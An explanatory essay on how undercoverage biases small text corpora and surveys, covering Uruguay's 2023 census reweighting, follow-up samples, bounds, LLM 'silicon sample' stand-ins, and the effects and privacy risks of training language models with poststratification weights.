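Chen and colleagues describe two ways a sample can fail to cover people. In stochastic undercoverage, whether a person can be reached depends on chance. In their example, a survey of shoppers at local shopping centers misses a consumer who stayed at home that week but could have gone. Everyone had some chance of taking part, so the usual weighting methods still apply if the researcher has measured what affects that chance. In deterministic undercoverage, some people had no chance of taking part. A survey that requires a computer and an internet connection excludes everyone who has neither, however long it runs.

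In a small corpus, it is hard to tell whether a group is missing by chance or because it was shut out. If a group makes up 0.5% of those who would contribute, a corpus of 500 authors has an 8% chance of including none of its members. With 1,500 authors, the chance is less than 0.1%. If a group still has no authors as the corpus grows, the corpus is probably closed, or nearly closed, to its members.

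Chen and colleagues suggest plotting each volunteer's recorded attributes as coordinates and drawing the smallest shape without dents that contains all the volunteers. People in a reference survey who fall outside the shape are probably ones the sample could not reach. With cell D empty, the other three cells form a triangle, and older people without a degree fall outside it. This check would miss people who cannot read unless the survey had recorded literacy.

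*60 years on, global literacy reaches 88%* (Banerjee, 2026) reports UNESCO figures of at least 739 million adults without basic literacy, almost two-thirds of them women. The adult literacy rate is 98.7% in Europe and North America, 76.5% in Central and Southern Asia and 68.5% in sub-Saharan Africa. Even a perfectly weighted written corpus would leave bounds 12 percentage points wide on a global estimate and more than 31 points wide on an estimate for adults in sub-Saharan Africa.

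Recruiting writers online also excludes people who don't use the internet. The International Telecommunication Union estimates that 2 billion people, about 24% of the world's population, are offline in 2026, according to IT-Online's *Despite 6,3bn people online, digital divides persist* (2026). Internet use is 93% in high-income countries and 32% in low-income ones, and 82% in cities and 63% in rural areas. These figures include children, so the shares for adults may differ somewhat.

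In rich countries, more people are discouraged from writing than unable to write. Das, Dhuldhoya and Sager (2026), in *Adult Literacy Is Mysteriously Declining Across Many High-Income Countries*, put the number of functionally illiterate American adults at 57 million, or 28%, up from 18% just over a decade ago. Most can read to some extent but struggle with forms and detailed directions. A few might contribute an essay, which would technically satisfy positivity, but a corpus of 500 could easily contain none. Including recorded speech, as the British National Corpus does, would let many of them take part.

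### Uruguay's 2023 census

Census-takers face the same problem when they cannot reach everyone. *Weighting a Census as a Non-Probability Sample* (Ferreira and Goyeneche, 2026) describes how Uruguay's national statistics institute reweighted its 2023 census, which missed an estimated 10.3% of a population of about 3.4 million, compared with 4.07% in 2011.

A separate evaluation survey showed whom the fieldworkers had missed. In Montevideo, the capital, the omission rate was about 18% in the lowest socioeconomic group and 3% in the highest. Among people aged 25 to 35 it was 14% to 15%, and in rural areas it was about double the national average. The people they counted were therefore older and better off than the population as a whole.

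Government records helped to restore the headcount. The institute searched state databases for "signs of life", meaning a person's dealings with public bodies, and added about 350,000 people. But the records gave only sex, age and approximate location. They lacked about a hundred core census variables, including education and housing conditions, so they could not show how the missing people lived.

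The institute also tested an old method, filling the gaps with answers copied from similar households that fieldworkers had counted. The estimates barely changed, because all the copied answers came from the kinds of household the census had reached.

The institute then calculated weights in two steps. It first estimated the omission rate in each of about 4,500 small areas. Households could complete the census online, but a fieldworker still had to visit each one to confirm the address and link the form to the dwelling. Where few online forms could be linked, fieldworkers had presumably struggled to contact other households too. If an area's estimated omission rate was 20%, each counted household there got a weight of 1/0.8 = 1.25. The institute capped these weights at 2.5.

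In the second step, it adjusted the weights to match the combined totals from fieldwork and records by sex, year of age and department (the country's main administrative division). It had first corrected the sizes of some towns and villages using other sources, including the number of residential electricity meters.

Weighting raised the measured level of deprivation. Among people the fieldworkers had counted, 17.3% lived in dwellings made of inadequate materials. The weighted figure was 18.1%, and the estimated share among the missed was 24.3%. The bias formula gives almost the same change:

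0.103 × (17.3 − 24.3) = −0.7 points

so the raw figure was about 0.7 points too low. The shift is small because nine-tenths of the population were in the data and the rest were only moderately different. For some groups the correction was larger. The estimated number of people in informal settlements rose by 22%, from 158,727 to 193,260.

Weighting could work because most of the people missed belonged to groups that had been partly counted. Even in Montevideo's lowest socioeconomic group, fieldworkers had counted about four-fifths of the people, so each counted household had to represent only a fraction of an uncounted one. The institute also had the evaluation survey, the state databases, the record of visits and the electricity meters. A researcher with a small corpus usually has census totals, but no record of the people who could have written and didn't.

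Ferreira and Goyeneche claim only to have reduced the bias. Their weights assume that counted and missed households in the same small area are alike after adjusting for age and sex, which the census data cannot confirm. The linking rate may partly reflect internet access rather than how hard people were to contact. People in informal work are more likely to be missing from state databases, and the method for locating people from those databases placed too many in cities. In scattered rural areas, the combined figures implied that fieldworkers had missed fewer than 4% of people, whereas the evaluation survey suggested roughly 20%.

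A ministry had counted homeless people separately. The institute gave each of them a weight of one because it had no information to justify counting any of them as more than one person. If the ministry missed some homeless people, the weights do not account for them.

### Asking a few of the missing people

A small random sample of the missing group addresses the problem directly. Chen and colleagues tested this in a simulated population of 20,000. They barred the 20% or 40% of people with the least access from volunteering, then drew about 1,000 volunteers from the rest. A separate random sample of 500 people supplied attributes but no answers. Within that sample, they then obtained answers from a fifth of those who appeared to be unrepresented among the volunteers, about 20 or 40 people.

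The table shows the hardest case, in which 40% of people could not volunteer and the models left out a curved relationship between an attribute and the answer:

| Method | Bias, relative to the true average | Mean squared error (× 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average of the volunteers | 35.7% | 159 |
| Five weighting and prediction methods | 7.9% to 12.7% | 11 to 24 |
| Adding a follow-up of about 40 people | −1.6% | 16 |

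The follow-up removed most of the bias, but its total error was no smaller than that of the best alternatives, because a sample of 40 people has a lot of chance error. When the models were correct, the other methods were nearly unbiased without a follow-up, and adding one roughly tripled or quadrupled the mean squared error. A follow-up therefore protects against a wrong model, but researchers can seldom tell from the volunteers whether they need one.

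In the 500-author example, even a very small follow-up is worthwhile. If a researcher finds a random sample of people from the empty cell D, and 32% of that cell hold the value, the estimate averages 51.8% with these standard errors:

| People asked in cell D | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|
| 10 | 6.1 |
| 20 | 4.5 |
| 40 | 3.4 |
| 100 | 2.5 |

Ignoring the cell causes a bias of 13.2 points, so ten interviews would be enough to halve the typical error. The researcher must choose the interviewees at random and try repeatedly to reach those who do not respond. If half refuse, the researcher still knows nothing about 20% of the population. If 32% of those who answer hold the value, the bounds on the population's share would be 45% to 65%, half as wide as before.

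People who cannot write can answer an interviewer, but a spoken answer to a direct question measures values differently than an essay does. Surveying some of the authors, as suggested earlier, would show how much the two measures differ.

Zhang proposes a different combination, in which the volunteers represent only themselves and a random sample represents everyone else. This suits very large sources, such as payment records that cover much of a country. In a population of 250 million adults, however, 500 authors would supply only 0.0002% of the estimate. A small corpus is useful only if its authors can represent other people like them, so the follow-up should target groups that the authors cannot represent.

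### Bounds and narrower claims

Without a follow-up, the researcher can report bounds. Bounds of 39% to 79% may look useless, but they do show that the corpus cannot establish whether a majority holds the value. The researcher can narrow them by stating assumptions about cell D:

| Assumption about cell D | Support in the population |
|---|---|
| None | 39 to 79% |
| Support is no higher than in the two neighboring cells | 39 to 63% |
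| Support is between 20% and 50% | 47 to 59% |
| Age and education combine as in the model above | 53.4% |

Each row is only as credible as its assumption. For example, an older survey might justify the 20% to 50% range if views have changed slowly since then. Martinez (2026), in *Measuring GEO Visibility*, discusses similar ranges for scores that measure how often AI search tools cite a source, and advises analysts to justify the range of assumptions before they look at the results. Otherwise they can pick the assumptions that give the answer they want.

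Alternatively, the researcher can narrow the population that the estimate describes. Chen and colleagues accept that claims about the people a sample covers can be valid, provided the researcher can clearly identify those people. The 65% figure, with a standard error of 2.8 points, is a sound estimate for young people and older graduates together if the authors in each cell resemble the rest of that cell. It would be wrong to present it as an estimate of what adults in general think.

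Narrowing the target population to groups with authors requires no new data, but the remaining population may be of little interest. For example, few readers want to know the average opinion of everyone except older people without a degree. The researcher also cannot describe the remaining population accurately if nobody recorded the attribute that kept people out. "Adults who can read" is a reasonable label for a written corpus, but no census counts "adults who were willing to prove their identity".

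### Model-generated stand-ins

A language model can produce answers for people nobody has interviewed. The researcher describes a person in a prompt, such as a woman of 70 who left school at 16, and asks the model to answer as she would. Researchers call a set of such answers a silicon sample. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026) cites an encouraging early study from 2023, in which Argyle and colleagues gave GPT-3 the backgrounds of real respondents to an American election survey. The model's answers correlated with the human ones at 0.90 to 0.94.

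People in a group disagree, so matching the group's average answer is not enough. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) proposes two tests for generated respondents. Their answers should be about as predictable from their descriptions as the answers of humans who fit the same descriptions, and they should differ from one another along as many dimensions as people do. The answers from the models it examined varied too little.

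*Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) reviews studies up to 2026 and reports that simulated samples consistently have too little variance and flatten groups or turn them into caricatures. For a yes-or-no value, this can also badly distort the average. If 32% of cell D hold the value and the model gives every stand-in the majority answer, none will hold it, and the population estimate would be 39%, the lowest figure the data allow.

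In *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026) tested the range and the pattern of views. They used 193 questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey of social, political and religious values, and ten groups, including women, Germans, conservatives and older people. In one method, they instructed a small model, Phi-3 Mini, to answer as a member of each group. In the other, they used versions of the same model already trained on Reddit posts from forums for each group.

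The trained versions came closer to the human answers on single questions for eight of the ten groups. They often overstated disagreement within a group, while the instructed model greatly understated it and sometimes gave one answer almost every time. The trained versions did worse for older people and people from the Middle East. Williams and colleagues suggest that Reddit may contain too few posts by these groups, so the stand-ins were weakest for groups that a corpus is also likely to lack.

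To test the pattern, the team looked at which answers go together across groups, for example whether groups that value family more also value respect for authority more. They calculated the correlation between every pair of questions, first from the human answers and then from the model's, and compared the two sets:

| Source of answers | Agreement with the human pattern |
|---|---|
| Model instructed to play each group | 0.158 |
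| Model trained on each group's posts | 0.090 |
| Human answers shuffled at random | −0.004 |
| One half of the human sample against the other | 0.999 |

Neither method came close to reproducing the pattern. Phi-3 Mini dates from 2024 and is far smaller than today's leading models, so the exact scores may not apply to them. The model also answered each question without seeing its earlier answers. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* cites more favorable evidence from a 2025 study by Ma and Powell, in which models predicted the links between pairs of attitudes fairly well at the aggregate level.

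The same review cites a 2026 comparison by Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė in which a purely statistical model of how answers vary together did as well as the best language-model respondents. It also cites a 2025 finding by Meister and colleagues that language models are better at describing a group's spread of answers than at reproducing it by answering as the group's members. A researcher might therefore do better to ask a model once what share of older people without a degree hold a value, and treat the reply as an expert's guess when setting bounds.

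Checking the model on other questions gives limited reassurance. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) cites research on the World Values Survey in which the bias in models' answers varied by topic. A model that is accurate about older people's views on religion may be wrong about their views on duties to family.

Generated respondents also make an estimate look more precise than it is. Suppose a model produces 200 stand-ins for cell D, and 45% of them hold the value. The population estimate is 57.0%, and the standard formula gives it a standard error of 2.2 points, as if 200 people had answered. The 95% interval, 52.7% to 61.3%, does not include the true 51.8%.

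Training on survey answers or interviews with individual people makes LLM survey simulations more faithful, according to *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*. The researcher has no such data for an absent group. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* asks what human evidence from the target group should lead an analyst to trust, correct or abandon synthetic answers. To get that evidence, the researcher would have to interview some of the missing people, and could then use their answers directly in the estimate.

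## Using the weights to train a language model

Instead of estimating how common a value is, a researcher might use the weights to train a language model, hoping that its answers and writing will reflect the population's values rather than the corpus's. In the 500-author example, poststratification uses only one fact about each author, whether they express the value, to produce the estimate of 51.8%. Training uses every word of the texts, so the weights also amplify heavily weighted authors' favorite topics and turns of phrase.

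### The weighted loss

A language model gives a probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Its loss on a token is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, and training adjusts the model to reduce the total loss. To keep prolific authors from dominating, the researcher divides each author's weight among that author's tokens:

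loss = (1 / *W*) × Σ*a* (*w*a / *T*a) × Σ*t* −log *p*(token *t* of author *a*, given the tokens before it)

Here *w*a is the author's weight, *T*a is the number of tokens the author wrote, and *W* is the sum of all the weights.

The weights on individual tokens can become extreme. Suppose an older author without a degree (cell D) has a weight of 8 and wrote 2,000 tokens, while a young graduate has a weight of 0.3 and wrote 20,000. Each of the older author's tokens then counts 267 times as much as each of the graduate's.

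The researcher can multiply the losses by the weights, as in the formula, or get the same balance by showing some authors' texts more often. If all the texts are equally long, a text from cell D has to appear about 27 times for every time a young graduate's text appears.

*Upsample or Upweight?* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2024) proves that weighting each author's loss is equivalent to drawing authors in proportion to their weights if the model processes the whole corpus before each adjustment. In practice, training adjusts the model after each small batch of texts. If a batch has texts by 20 authors drawn evenly from the corpus, there is a 36% chance that none of them is from cell D, and the loss for anyone who is from cell D counts eight times. Drawing authors in proportion to their weights instead puts an average of eight people from cell D in each batch.

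Li and colleagues compared multiplying losses with repeating texts on a model that translated English into Czech and Romanian, using 56 million sentence pairs for Czech and 600,000 for Romanian. The size of the adjustments to the model varied much more between batches with multiplied losses (a variance of 2.25) than with repeated texts (0.62). The model learned Romanian faster with repetition, but heavy repetition could cause overfitting, where the model keeps improving on the training sentences but gets worse at new ones. Their remedy is to repeat the scarce texts heavily at first and then return to the natural mix. With a weighted corpus, training would then end on the skewed mix of authors, which could undo part of the correction.

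### Why the effect of weights can fade

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found that weights can lose their effect as training goes on. They trained a network to tell cats from dogs using 5,000 pictures of each, and multiplied the loss for one class by as little as 1/256. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many new pictures the network labelled as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, most of the weights no longer had a detectable effect. L2 regularization, a penalty on large parameters, restored some of the effect. Removing pictures of one class did change the predictions, and weighting the loss did not offset that change.

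A large network can classify every training picture correctly. Weights determine which errors matter most, so they have little influence once no errors are left. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) explains mathematically why this influence fades, and *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) reproduces the effect on synthetic data.

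Fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, usually stops well before that point. Byrd and Lipton fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, to recognize paraphrases. With the more extreme weights, its predictions took over 100 passes through the data to settle, whereas fine-tuning usually lasts three or four. Weights would therefore probably affect a short training run, but how much would depend on when the researcher stops.

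The effect of the weights also depends on whether the authors all answer the same question. If all 500 answer yes or no to one question about family duties, the model cannot predict every answer correctly, because the answers to that question differ. The weighted loss is lowest when the model gives "yes" a probability of 51.8%, and the unweighted loss when it gives 68.6%, however long training continues. Essays, by contrast, each have their own opening, so a model that has seen them often enough can memorize how each one continues, and the weights then have little effect.

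In *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested poststratified training in the easier setting, where many people judge the same text. They simulated 12 labels for each of 3,000 tweets, based on real judgments of whether the tweet was offensive. Half of the simulated people were quicker to take offence. They deleted half of that group's labels at random, duplicated each remaining label to restore the balance, and fine-tuned a small language model on the result.

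For offensive language, training with the copies brought the model's probabilities about as close to the true share of people who found a tweet offensive as training on the full set of labels did. Without the copies, the error grew as the two groups' views moved further apart. A standard accuracy score barely changed, so a researcher who looked only at that score would have missed the benefit. For hate speech, which was much rarer, copying brought no clear improvement except on the most ambiguous tweets.

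Weighting a corpus of essays is harder than this test. The largest weight in the test was only twice the smallest, compared with 27 times in the 500-author example. The team also deleted labels at random, so the remaining people resembled the missing ones.

### Twenty-five authors with 40% of the training signal

Each author in cell D supplies 1.6% of the training signal, as much as 27 young graduates combined. If one author in the cell writes only about racing pigeons, 1.6% of the signal is about pigeons, although hardly anyone in the population keeps them. With only 25 people in the cell, the model may learn individual habits instead of what the group shares. A poststratified estimate is also less reliable with so few people, but it has a standard error that shows this, and a trained model does not.

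Image classifiers show how this can go wrong. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025) reports that networks memorize examples from small groups in a few of their neurons but do poorly on new examples from the same groups. *FairDropout* (2025) finds a similar gap between training and test accuracy for blond men, the minority group in its pictures.

Milder weights might do better. *Optimizing importance weighting in the presence of sub-population shifts* (2024) treats the choice of weights as a trade-off between bias and variance. When only the last layer of a network was retrained, weights chosen for that trade-off performed better than the standard ones. For cell D this would probably mean a weight below 8, which would leave some of the author skew, as capping does.

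Mixing in other text also makes repetition safer. Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, carried out more than 2,000 training runs in which they combined a scarce kind of text, such as German, with fresh general text. The best number of repetitions reached 15 to 20, compared with the usual rule of about four when the whole dataset repeats. The number of repetitions is

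*r* = *h* × *D*total / *D*target

where *h* is the scarce text's share of the training tokens, *D*total is the number of tokens in the whole run, and *D*target is the number of different tokens in the scarce text. If each of the 500 authors wrote 10,000 tokens, cell D has 250,000. With 40% of the signal, its texts appear 8 times in a run of 5 million tokens and 24 times in a run of 15 million. If fresh general text makes up nine-tenths of the mix, cell D's share falls to 4%, and the run can reach 125 million tokens before its texts have appeared 20 times.

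Essays may tolerate less repetition than this. *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2026) found that the best number of repetitions was about five for mathematics and lower for Wikipedia, code and medical text. The harder a kind of text was to predict, the fewer repetitions it could tolerate, and personal essays are probably hard to predict.

Mixing general text into the fine-tuning data can also help. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (Kotha and Liang, 2026) found that, in experiments with 4 million tokens of scarce text, this could help as much as having 1.87 times as much scarce text. But the researcher rarely knows enough about who wrote the general text to weight it by author.

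*Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that repeating the training data improves fine-tuning on long worked solutions. The gains level off when the model predicts almost every token of the training texts correctly. A model trained to that point on essays by real people might also reveal what they wrote.

### Recovering personal details

Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026) measured this risk in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*. They put email addresses and phone numbers into the training data of four small models, then prompted the models with the words that came just before each one. Llama 3.2 1B reproduced 16% of the details that appeared five times in the data, 64% of those that appeared ten times and 95% of those that appeared 20 times. Gemma 3 1B reproduced 8% at 20 copies, but 62% at 50. Details in cell D's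 texts could therefore be at serious risk if the researcher made 27 copies. Larger models tend to memorize more, and after fewer repetitions, according to the research that *FictionalQA* (2025) reviews.

Small differences in weight may be harmless. *Interrogating LLM design under a fair learning doctrine* (2025) examined documents that the makers of a large training collection had upweighted. The upweighting had little effect on how much of a document the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model memorized word for word.

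Noor and colleagues also tried differentially private training, which limits each example's influence on the model and adds noise. None of their 9,600 attempts to recover a detail then succeeded, but Llama's accuracy at judging whether one sentence follows from another fell from 79% to 47%. Limiting each example's influence can also cancel much of the effect of a weight of 8 if the researcher applies the weights by multiplying losses.

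A model can reveal that someone contributed even if it reproduces nothing they wrote, because one person's texts tend to resemble each other in vocabulary and subject. *User Inference Attacks on Large Language Models* (2023) describes an attack in which someone who has other samples of a person's writing tests whether the fine-tuned model predicts those samples unusually well. Giving cell D's authors more weight could make this attack more likely to succeed against the people who were already easiest to recognize.

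### Training to match an estimate

The alternative is to leave the corpus unweighted and estimate the population's values separately. The researcher can then use the estimate as a target, for example by adding a penalty to the training loss:

loss = text loss + λ × Σ*k* *P*k × log(*P*k / *Q*k)

*P*k is the estimated share of the population that would give answer *k* to a question, *Q*k is the model's probability of giving that answer, and λ sets how much the penalty counts. The sum is called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and it is zero only when the model's probabilities match the estimated shares. *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* (2025) uses it to train models on the survey answers of particular groups.

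This approach doesn't require anyone's text to appear 27 times. It also lets the researcher test how the uncertainty of the estimate affects the model. The 95% interval in the 500-author example runs from 43.8% to 59.8%, so the researcher could train one model towards each end and see whether the two behave differently. However, any error in the estimate will carry over to the model.

*Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (Jo, 2026) shows that such training can carry over to new questions. Jo trained Llama 3.2 1B on American answers to about 1,000 questions from Pew surveys. On questions left out of training, the average distance between the model's answers and the public's was 0.13, using a measure that accounts for how far apart the answer options are. The untrained model averaged 0.22 over all the questions. Training on one topic improved the match on almost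 every other topic, especially related ones. For example, training on politics helped with questions about trust in institutions.

Yet the model's ordinary writing hardly changed. Its replies to Jo's open questions, including what it thought about the death penalty and universal healthcare, were not discernibly different from before. Jo suggests this is because the training covered only the letters of multiple-choice answers. Training a model on short written answers from a quiz show did change its writing, but not usefully. It broke off about a third of its stories early and left out the punchlines of its jokes.

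Training a model to give answers as varied as people's also takes a fair amount of data. In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) fine-tuned four small models on three large opinion surveys. Before training, two answers from the same model to the same question typically matched 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as two people's answers did, except in one model that started close to the human rate. With more than about 3,000 examples, all four models came within 10% of the human rate. With fewer, the answers of the model that had started close to it became much less varied.

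Each example in that study is one person's answer to one question, so 500 authors who each answered six questions would supply 3,000 examples, but from only 500 people. Matching the variety of answers also doesn't guarantee matching the answers themselves, because two randomly chosen people agree 58% of the time whether 70% of the population says yes or 30% does.

A researcher who balances survey data by sampling from it should keep the person as the unit of sampling, just as the author is the unit in a corpus. *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (2026) describes choosing respondents first and then including their answers, which keeps each person's views together.

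A model can match human answers to single questions without having learned how values fit together. Williams and colleagues trained models on Reddit posts, and the models matched single answers fairly well. But when they compared broad topics, such as religious and political values, the links between topics in the models' answers bore no relation to those in the human answers (a correlation of −0.02).

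The estimate can also be used only as a test. The researcher trains on the unweighted corpus, measures how far the model's answers are from the estimate, and reports the gap. This leaves the skew in the model, but it doesn't risk the side effects of training to match a target.

### Testing on held-out authors and a probability survey

To test whether weighted training worked, the researcher needs a second model trained the same way but without weights. The researcher should hold out the same fifth of the authors in each cell when training both models, which keeps the weights unchanged. The researcher has to hold out whole authors rather than individual essays, because a model that has memorized an author's style will also predict that author's other essays well.

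If the weighted model has learned something that the authors in cell D share, it should predict the five held-out authors from that cell better than the unweighted model does. If it does better only on the 20 authors it was trained on, it has probably memorized them. Five authors are too few for a firm conclusion, so the researcher should train the model five times, holding out a different fifth of the cell's authors each time.

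Better prediction could still be due to style or subject matter rather than values. The researcher should therefore give the held-out authors a short questionnaire and ask both models the same questions. This would not show whether the authors differ from people who never contributed, since the held-out authors are volunteers too.

To test whether weighting helped, the researcher needs a probability survey with questions that were not used to train the model or set a target. Suppose that, according to the survey, 47% of the public holds the value, and the model answers yes 66% of the time without weights and 55% with them. Weighting has cut the gap from 19 points to 8. A survey of 1,000 people has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so an improvement of a point or two would mean little. The researcher should also compare the answers for each cell, because errors in different groups can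 cancel out in the total.

Each version needs several training runs, because chance alone can change a model's answers. In Byrd and Lipton's experiment with cats and dogs, among networks that differed only in their random starting point, an average of 78% agreed on the label of a given test picture. If the gap between weighted and unweighted models is no larger than the gaps between runs of the same version, the weights may have had no effect.

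Finally, the researcher should have both models write short essays on the subject, and ask readers to code them the same way as the authors' texts, without knowing which model wrote which. Jo's multiple-choice training changed the survey answers without visibly changing the writing, so the survey comparison alone could make the training look more successful than it was.
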